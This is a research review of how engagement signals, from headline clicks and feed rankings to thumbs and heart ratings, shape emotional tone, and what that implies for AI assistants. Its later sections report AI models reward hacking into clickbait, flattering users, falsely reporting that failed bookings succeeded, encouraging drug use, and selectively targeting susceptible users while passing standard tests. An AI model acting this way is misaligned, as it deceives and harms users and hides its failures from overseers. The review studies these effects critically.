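Click rates at Upworthy fell steeply over the test period. In Robertson and colleagues' model, a headline that ran one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, a change far larger than any effect of wording. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new, and Upworthy says the style lost its novelty and fell out of favour around 2014.

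Novelty may not fully explain the decline, because nobody randomized the dates, and Upworthy's audience and the rest of the web were also changing. The decline was in clicks overall, so it doesn't show that negative words in particular lost their effect. If readers do tire of a style, a model trained on last year's clicks could learn to use that style when it is already losing its effect, and would need newer data to unlearn it.

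### Headlines on other sites

Upworthy was an unusual site, so this evidence may not apply to others. Gligorić and colleagues noted that an earlier study of headline tests from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, agreed with theirs on emotion. However, that study found that any one style of headline made only a marginal difference.

A much larger comparison, however, found no average effect of negative wording. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combined more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world. The effect varied widely between sites, with negative headlines doing better on some and worse on others. Fearful and angry wording showed no clear average effect either. More intense emotion was associated with very slightly more clicks, but the statistical model included about sixty features of wording, so a result that weak could easily be chance.

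The study also included five experiments with 8,369 participants to find out why sites differed. In some of them, participants imagined looking either for trustworthy news or for something fun, then rated how likely they were to read various headlines. Negative language made people looking for trustworthy news suspect manipulation and made them less willing to read, even on important topics. The same language could make headlines more appealing to people looking for fun. The difference between sites seemed to come from the audiences they attract rather than from the sites themselves. The experiments measured what people said they would read, which is weaker evidence than clicks, but they offer a plausible reason why a result from Upworthy might not hold at a financial newspaper.

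Readers' preference for simple writing seems to hold more consistently across outlets. *Reading dies in complexity* analysed 7,371 headline experiments that The Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022, along with Upworthy's, and found that simpler headlines got more clicks at both.

The Max Planck Society's *Journalism: Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes a study of about 40 million English-language headlines, which became longer and more negative over two decades at outlets of every quality. The 398-platform result makes the rise in negativity harder to explain, because if negative headlines don't get more clicks on average, publishers had little reason to write more of them for clicks alone. The researchers suggest cheaper production, a general change in style and tougher competition as possible causes. Another possibility is that publishers wanted readers to share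 their articles as well as open them.

### Clicking in private, sharing in public

Other people can see what someone shares but usually not what they click. Robertson and colleagues think this may explain why fear and anger did so poorly in their data when earlier research had linked them to online sharing. Someone who shares an article may want to warn friends, show loyalty to a group or look well informed. People also share only a fraction of what they read, so what they share can differ a good deal in tone from what they open.

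*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative articles. They were also more inclined to share negative political articles when these were about an opposing group. The 1.91 figure isn't comparable to Upworthy's 2.3% because the sharing study compared different articles, and a negative article usually reports different events as well as using different words. Gligorić and colleagues also cite conflicting research on The New York Times, in which readers more often shared positive articles and articles with high-arousal emotions.

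Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, so headline clicks are a better guide to them than shares are. A user who asks about a headache isn't trying to impress anyone with the answer. Evidence that outrage spreads on social media, where ranking systems often count shares and comments, therefore doesn't by itself show that outrage would increase engagement in a chat.

### When a language model writes the headlines

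Human editors wrote Upworthy's headlines, but researchers have since trained language models on its tests, which is much closer to how clicks might change an assistant. *From What Works to Why It Works* used 23,437 tested headlines to compare ordinary fine-tuning on winners with a method that also gives the model explanations of why headlines win. A second model proposes possible explanations from small batches of test results, and the researchers keep the set that most improves the writing.

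With the ordinary method, which trains models only on click-through rates, the headlines used sensational phrases dozens of times as often as before, according to ScienceBlog. Sudhir, a Yale researcher who presented the method in 2026, describes this as reward hacking. The models learned to write clickbait without being asked to, from data in which such phrases were presumably only somewhat more common among the winning headlines, much as the theory of over-optimization predicts.

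Human evaluators preferred the headlines from the explanation-guided model, by 38% to 31.5%, and these contained less clickbait and hyperbole, though the researchers had not targeted either. People described the click-trained headlines as catchy but suspicious. But these preferences don't show which headlines would get more clicks in a real test, since people may click on things they say they dislike. The experiment is good evidence that training on clicks can make a model's language more sensational, but weaker evidence that it makes the language more alarming, because a sensational headline can be about something delightful or surprising as easily as something dangerous.

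Developers can also steer a model away from clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as an excess of ordinary engagement cues. It guides the model with two scorers, one that favours engaging headlines and one that penalizes clickbait.

Newsrooms already use AI to write headlines for testing. Media Minute's *Rules Of AI Engagement* reports Chartbeat figures in which AI-assisted headlines had a 32% lift in click-through rate, compared with 6% for headlines from tests without AI. But AI-assisted headlines had little advantage when the two kinds competed directly, so the larger lift may come from newsrooms that adopt AI testing more ambitiously. The figures also don't show whether the AI-assisted headlines were more emotional.

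### From a headline to an assistant's reply

A headline has to persuade someone to open an article they haven't asked for. An assistant's user has already asked a question and will usually read the reply however it opens, so one of the main reasons for writing a striking headline doesn't apply.

Some of what an assistant leaves for the user to open or request is much like a headline, such as a notification about an unfinished conversation or the label on a link. A teaser at the end of a reply works in nearly the same way as Upworthy's half-told stories, except that the user answers it instead of clicking. If a company chooses the wording of such items by clicks, headline tests are fairly direct evidence about what wording it might end up with.

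How people react to negative language in an assistant's reply may depend on why they are using the assistant. Someone who asks about a headache generally wants a trustworthy answer, and the experiments in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* suggest that they would find heavily negative language manipulative. Someone chatting for entertainment might enjoy it. Rewarding clicks could therefore favour different tones in different kinds of conversation, even within one product.

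Headline tests may also underestimate the effect of alarm. Upworthy's stories were mostly about other people, so a reader who found one frightening could simply scroll past it. A user who reads "This could be a brain bleed" about their own head can't dismiss it so easily, and may well ask another question or open a link to find out more. Upworthy's fear result is good evidence against a general rule that frightening words attract clicks, but it doesn't show how people respond to a frightening answer about themselves.

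## Do engagement-ranked feeds favour anger and fear?

Upworthy's tests counted only clicks, which are private and happen before a person has read the story. Social media companies also count comments, shares and emoji reactions, and use them to decide which posts each person sees. The complaint that engagement metrics reward outrage is mostly about these feeds. Researchers have tested that complaint on thousands of users, and the evidence is much stronger for anger than for fear.

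### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the platform gathers a pool of posts it could show. For each post, a model predicts the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. X, the platform called Twitter until July 2023, gives this formula in its 2026 description of its ranking code:

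score = Σ weight × P(action)

The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights, which can matter as much as anything users do. Suppose a feed has to rank two posts, one explaining how to claim a tax refund and the other accusing the local council of wasting money.

| | Tax refund post | Council post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 1% (a heart) | 5% (an angry face) |
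| Score if any reaction counts as one like | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Score if any reaction counts as five likes | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Score if a heart counts as two likes and an angry face as nothing | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The council post ranks first once a reaction counts for more than two likes. Users feel and do the same things in every case, and only the weights differ.

Real feeds have given some actions much more weight than others. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, quotes a reading of Twitter's 2023 code by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. In his reading, a like was worth half a retweet, while a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets. Under those weights, a post that starts an argument could easily outrank one that many people quietly approve of.

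Platforms also subtract points for some responses. According to Social Media Today, X's newer system gives a weight of −234 to a predicted report, −59 to a mute, −43 to a tap on "not interested" and −31 to a block. The anger a post causes can therefore make it rank higher or lower, depending on whether people argue with it or report it.

### Facebook's reaction weights

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family. The company presented this as better for people than passive scrolling. Allen considered Twitter's heavy weighting of replies very similar to this change.

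Emoji reactions were part of the same effort to get people to respond to each other. Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in 2016. From 2017 it counted each of them as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article that relied on internal documents Frances Haugen, a former employee, had given to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nieman Lab (2021) summarises Facebook's reasoning that people were talking to each other less on the platform, and that an emoji suggested a post had made a stronger impression than a like would.

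Facebook gave all five emojis the same weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the article's headline wrongly suggests Facebook singled out anger for a bonus. The equal weighting makes the episode more relevant to AI assistants, because it shows that Facebook set out to reward strong reactions in general. Angry posts benefited because they tended to produce them.

One employee warned that the plan could let in more "spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In November 2019, an internal study found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content than on other political and health posts. Canal Meio, a Brazilian outlet, carries the Post's account of the study.

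Facebook lowered the weight of the angry emoji and later set it to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the lower weight limited the spread of low-quality posts. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that the company acted because users disliked seeing angry reactions, and that "love" and "sad" ended up worth two likes each. A blogger's summary of the Post article, *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that setting the weight to zero did not affect engagement. This evidence is thin, but if it is right, the extra anger was not increasing use of Facebook.

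### An audit of Twitter

Facebook's documents link angry reactions to bad content, but they don't show how much angrier the ranking made an ordinary person's feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) measured this on Twitter.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and covered the page so they couldn't read the posts yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they said what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.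 Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The table gives the share of posts in which readers detected at least a slight degree of each emotion.

| Emotion the author expressed | All posts: chronological | All posts: algorithm | Political posts: chronological | Political posts: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 18% | 26% | 52% | 62% |
| Anxiety | 23% | 28% | 44% | 46% |
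| Sadness | 17% | 21% | 38% | 42% |
| Happiness | 52% | 53% | 24% | 24% |

Angry posts were about 40% more common in the algorithm's selection than in the chronological feed, and anxious or sad posts were about 20% more common. Anxiety is the closest of these measures to alarm, although an anxious post isn't necessarily alarming, and nobody checked whether the facts warranted the feeling. Among political posts, the algorithm raised anger far more than anxiety. Of the political posts it selected, 44% attacked the other political side, compared with 37% in the chronological feed.

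Reading the algorithm's posts made people somewhat angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the posts to leave readers happier and less upset. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring people back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. For political posts, anger was the only one of the four feelings that clearly rose in readers.

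People tend to overestimate how outraged the writer of a post is. Brady, Luo and colleagues found this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* by asking writers how they had felt. The percentages above may therefore be too high. The gap between the feeds is more reliable, because the same readers judged both, and GPT-4 found a similar gap when it labelled the posts.

Engagement may not have caused the whole gap. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, wrote 1,387 of the posts the algorithm chose, about one in twelve, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter was artificially boosting him, which he denied. The chronological feeds were also full of news organisations that post all day. Reuters appeared 532 times in them and hardly ever in the algorithm's selection. Some of the extra anger may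 reflect the loss of many flatly written news posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, which describes a 2026 audit of X, notes that X's algorithmic feed also draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, so comparing it with a chronological feed measures a change in the pool of posts as well as in their order.

### What people choose and what they say they want

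In economics, people's revealed preferences are what their actions suggest they want, and their stated preferences are what they say they want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so their revealed preference was for the algorithm.

When Milli and colleagues asked people which posts they wanted, the preference for the algorithm's posts almost disappeared. People wanted 65% of the algorithm's posts and 63% of the chronological ones. They wanted a smaller share of the algorithm's political posts (56%, compared with 60% of the chronological ones) and rejected a larger share (22%, compared with 16%). The algorithm was apparently best at finding angry political posts, for which engagement was the poorest guide to what people said they wanted.

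The researchers then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten posts each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had judged. These feeds contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. They also contained less political hostility, but mainly because people had rejected posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

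When posts were ranked by what people said they wanted, much of the anger disappeared, but the kind that flattered them remained. The researchers could partly fix this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts. They had only twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. With more to choose from, a real platform might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

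More recent work on X finds a similar mismatch. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users about their personal values. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers think this happens because people engage more with posts they disagree with, which the ranking treats as a sign that they want more.

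### What happens when researchers change the feed

An audit compares two feeds at one moment. To measure how a feed affects people over time, researchers have to change it for some users and not for others.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered participants' X feeds without the company's help. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for partisan violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, the extension moved them far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. In all, 1,256 people finished the study.

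People rated their current feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by 5 points and sadness by 4 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by the same amounts when they saw more. Calm and excitement didn't change. A survey after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotion, but feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by a little over 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, becoming warmer among people who had seen fewer hostile posts and colder among those who had seen more.

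These effects are modest, given that the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts. More surprisingly, neither change had a clear effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which the algorithm favoured angry political posts. One possible explanation is that Piccardi and colleagues could compare only posts that X had already selected. A moderate post that gets into an engagement-ranked feed presumably has some other quality that attracts engagement, so hostile and moderate posts could look equally engaging there even if hostile posts are more engaging on average.

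Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers there can know exactly what the algorithm is doing. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,000 American users used one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the feed ranked by predicted engagement increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. (Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, from the same university, puts the increase in political posts at 57.3%, so the exact size is unclear.) No owner could have boosted his own posts in this feed, so the experiment gives better evidence that ranking by engagement itself favours outrage than the Twitter audit does.

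The third feed reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. It contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more when they used it.

Other experiments found no measurable effect on polarization or political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. Users with chronological feeds did see different content, and they used the platforms less. The experiments are good evidence against large, quick effects on political attitudes, but they don't contradict the finding that engagement ranking selects angrier posts.

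Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why switching an algorithm off may do so little. In 2023 they assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and became more conservative on some current issues, while people who switched away from it didn't change their views. Those who switched to it began following conservative activists and kept following them, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed the activists' posts. Neither switch affected well-being or hostility between parties. The algorithm also showed 21.5% more posts from entertainment accounts and 58% fewer from news organisations, so engagement can favour amusement as well as anger.

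*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these experiments, tested five alternative rankings meant to improve feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people for up to six months. On average, the rankings reduced hostility between parties by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations and didn't affect well-being. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, so less divisive content isn't automatically more pleasant. Still, if a platform can make its feed less divisive and lose only seconds of daily use, engagement can't depend very heavily on divisive content.

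### Selection, learning and taste

A feed can become angrier because the algorithm selects angry posts, authors learn to write them, or the audience likes them. These causes need different remedies, and most studies can't fully separate them.

The Bluesky experiment best isolates the effect of selection, because it assigned people to rankings at random. Even so, an engagement ranking favours angry posts only if its predictions about the audience, and the weights on those predictions, give them high scores. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that automated audits are commonly criticised on these grounds: without accounting for users' behaviour, they can't show that the algorithm is what amplifies a kind of post.

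Audiences do seem to have some taste for moral anger. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes work in which each word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Milli and colleagues report that attempts to replicate this kind of result have been mixed. On Upworthy, moral words reduced clicks, perhaps because clicks, unlike retweets, are not public.

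Likes and shares can change what people post. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets, using a classifier trained to recognise moral outrage. When a user's outraged tweets earned twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller among people with a longer history of tweeting, perhaps because they had already learned what earned likes and shares. It was also weaker or absent for negative language in general, so it was fairly specific to outrage.

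That study was observational, so something else, such as a growing scandal, could have raised both the likes and the next day's outrage. The researchers adjusted for several such possibilities, and two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter supported their interpretation. In the later Bluesky experiment, however, the feed people saw didn't significantly change what they posted over eight weeks.

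If authors do learn to write angry posts, comparisons with a chronological feed will underestimate the total effect of ranking by engagement, because those posts make the chronological feed angrier too. Social Media Today reports that Harvard researchers found a sharp rise in anger on the platform between 2013 and 2025, both in what policymakers posted and in what audiences responded to. This fits the idea that authors and audiences reinforce each other, although politics outside the platform also changed a lot in those years.

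### How far the comparison with assistants holds

A feed chooses among posts that people have already written, whereas an assistant writes something new for one person. This makes some of the evidence on feeds less relevant to assistants and some of it more relevant.

Much of the anger in feeds depends on having an audience, and a private conversation with an assistant has none. An assistant also has to stick to the question. A feed can replace a dull post about taxes with a furious one about the council, but an assistant that brought up the council when someone asked about a headache would seem broken. Political outrage in feeds is therefore a poor reason to expect it from assistants.

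An assistant is more like the people who write posts than like the feed that ranks them. A feed can promote an angry post only if somebody has written one, but training changes what an assistant writes. An assistant trained on users' reactions is much like the Twitter users who learned from their likes, except that it learns from far more feedback and a developer can push the learning as far as the KL penalty allows. If users did reward anger or alarm, an assistant could therefore change more than the 2–3% that Brady and colleagues found in people. It could also fit the emotion to each user, while a feed can only choose from existing posts.

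X's formula counts a furious reply as engagement. A company that measured engagement with its assistant by counting messages would make the same mistake, because a worried follow-up such as "You frightened me for nothing. Are you sure?" would add as much to the total as a grateful one.

Users sometimes tell an assistant about a conflict with someone, such as a landlord, a sister or an ex-husband. The assistant can then take sides much as a partisan post does, and the drawback of ranking by stated preference matters most in these cases. When people chose their own posts, they removed attacks on their own side and kept attacks on the other. A user rating answers about a family quarrel may likewise mark down one that defends the sister and approve one that condemns her.

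## What do assistants learn from users' ratings and reactions?

People rate an answer after reading it, so a frightening opening that might attract a click can still get a thumbs-down if the answer is useless or upsetting. Most of the evidence suggests that ratings favour agreement and warmth, so they seem unlikely to make an assistant more alarming in general. They can still produce other kinds of escalation, because an assistant that agrees with an angry user may leave that user angrier.

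### Early evidence of sycophancy

By 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all training assistants on human judgements, and some researchers suspected that this taught the assistants to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from these companies. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when they claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

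The researchers tested whether human judgements encouraged this behaviour using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' ratings. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers then worked out which features predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Even an effect of this size could matter, because a 55% win rate was enough to make alarming answers common in the simple model of training.

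Training on such judgements had a less consistent effect. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of several things the reward model scores highly.

### How strongly people favour agreement

A fair test of sycophancy has to check whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta did this for three collections of human ratings. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether it should have agreed. The last column of the table covers only users who made a mistaken moral or personal claim, such as that a cruel remark to a friend was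 fair. It gives the share of preferred answers that agreed with the user more than the alternative did, minus the share that agreed less.

| Collection and raters | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap for mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers in the role of users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: real users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
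| Community Alignment: recruited raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, real users strongly favoured agreement on the questions where an outsider would want the assistant to object. This result may come from a fairly small group of examples, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100.

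People also prefer an AI that agrees with them when they discuss their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people described a real conflict to an AI that either took their side or criticized their actions. Those whose side it took became about one point more convinced they were right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the replies about half a point higher in quality and said they were more likely to return. When participants in the experiments wrote to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after agreeable advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

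Existing assistants often give agreeable advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

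In a further experiment, the researchers varied both the tone and the content of the advice. Telling people they were right, in either tone, made them feel more in the right and less willing to apologize. Using a warm, humanlike tone instead of a neutral, machinelike one had neither effect.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so their participants may simply have disliked criticism. Two later experiments included an ordinary assistant, and neither found that people wanted more agreement than that assistant already gave them.

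Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions with it or ask for comments on their emails. When users pressed it to change correct answers, the ordinary version stayed accurate 60% of the time, compared with 82% for a version told to put accuracy first and 9% for a version told to agree with almost everything. Users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the very agreeable version no higher than the ordinary one. People who received the accurate version's comments wrote emails about as good as everyone else's. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small differences.

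In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people took advice from a chatbot on decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the option a person was leaning towards than against it. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot's slanted advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because it contained information they had lacked. These were mostly calm decisions about money and policy, so the results may not hold for someone furious with a relative.

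Together, the experiments suggest that approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of today's assistants and then levels off or falls. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best, as one would expect if companies have tuned them to ratings for years. But both experiments increased sycophancy by instructing a model to agree, which can produce clumsy flattery. Training on ratings could instead produce the kinds of sycophancy people enjoy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, separates excitement from obsequiousness, and only excitement was associated with a favourable view of the AI.

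### Whether ratings are to blame

Assistants might be sycophantic even without training on anyone's ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating users and accepting their view of a situation, the pretrained models scored 41% to 53%. Fine-tuning on example answers added 27 to 35 percentage points. Training on preferences between answers then changed the scores by only −2 to +4 points. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

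This is good evidence that ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the main one, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. Some scores were already above 90% before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Example answers often come from existing models, so they can pass on habits that earlier ratings encouraged. Shapira and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on human preferences made a different model more sycophantic than it was after fine-tuning.

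Meta and OpenAI have each trained a finished product on its own users' reactions and described the results. Yang and colleagues did not study this kind of training either.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

People using the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart. About one reply in a thousand got one, and hearts were especially common in companionship chats, recommendations and help with personal writing. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. Given a reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

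The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness, as judged by a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences, and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions and tested each version on at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
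| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain is well established, but the 9.7% gain is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the averages understate the effect on emotional conversations.

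The most visible change was in tone, as replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. When a user expressed gratitude, for example, the baseline model wished them a wonderful day, while a reply with a higher predicted chance of getting a heart wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". A thank-you doesn't call for such strong feeling, so this is emotional escalation, but of warmth, which is nearly the opposite of alarm.

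Han and colleagues' reward model, trained on users' heart reactions, sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom give hearts to replies that turn them down. Training on hearts might discourage proportionate warnings for the same reason, although they didn't report testing this.

The trained models also ended conversations more readily. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as "How can I help you further?") as the baseline. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably from users who had already decided to leave. The reward model scored farewells highly anyway, so training produced more of them, a form of reward hacking that works against longer conversations. The version with the largest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

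Han and colleagues give an example of how cheerfulness can replace an attempt to understand the user. A user says the day is going badly. The baseline reply offers sympathy and asks what is on their mind. The higher-scoring reply drops the question, assures them that "tough times are temporary" and lists resources. The user hasn't said what is wrong, so the assistant has no basis for saying it is temporary.

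A heart is an emotional label, so the experiment's results may not apply to other ratings. If Meta had trained on laughing faces instead, the model might have told more jokes. Facebook's angry emoji tended to reward a very different kind of content.

### The GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up isn't tied to a particular emotion, and OpenAI's trouble with using it as a reward signal shows how training on approval can escalate almost any feeling. OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after finishing the release. The update combined a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with more recent data and changes to how the model used its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

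OpenAI gave favourable A/B tests more weight than some testers' doubts, but those tests missed the problem. Its automatic tests, which generally looked good, missed it too, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI said the model was fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions, "validating doubts" and "reinforcing negative emotions". A model that aims to please can do all of these things by agreeing with users, depending on what they bring to the conversation.

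Suppose a woman writes that a colleague took credit for her work and that she is thinking of resigning tonight. A proportionate assistant might acknowledge that this is infuriating, then ask what happened and suggest waiting until morning. A sycophantic assistant agrees with everything she says, tells her that the colleague betrayed her and that walking out would be brave, and leaves her angrier and feeling more rushed.

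Rewarding an assistant for agreement amplifies whatever emotion users already feel, whether anger, hope or, presumably, fear. A user already convinced that an ordinary headache is a tumour could get an alarming reply from a model that never raises an alarm unprompted. Counting frightening words across all conversations could easily miss this effect, because most users aren't frightened when they start.

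This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which published no figures and didn't test the effect of the thumbs signal alone. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and later evidence supports this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models.

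### Learning to target susceptible users

OpenAI's model was too agreeable with a great many people, so the problem became obvious within days. Williams and colleagues showed in simulation that training on thumbs can also produce a model that misbehaves with only a few. They used language models to play the users and trained mainly a small Llama model in four settings:

- Users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and approved if it encouraged them.
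- Users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

In every setting, the model learned to do whatever won approval. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In cases like smoking, the simulated users were made to enjoy themselves if they went ahead and smoked, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it clearly shows that training can make a model hide danger rather than exaggerate it.

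In the booking setting, besides lying, the model sometimes cast doubt on the trip after a booking had failed, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If the user gave up on the trip, the model avoided a bad rating for the failed booking. This is a mild case, but it suggests that training on ratings can encourage an assistant to worry users when that distracts them from its own failure.

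Users of a therapy chatbot would probably not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. These users' background descriptions suggested, for example, that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the model could evidently use other cues. The researchers tested this kind of targeting only in the therapy setting.

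Such behaviour is hard to detect. Even models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% susceptible users was indistinguishable from the original on them. Reading real conversations might not help much either. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none. Extra safety training and filters on the training data only partly reduced the problem.

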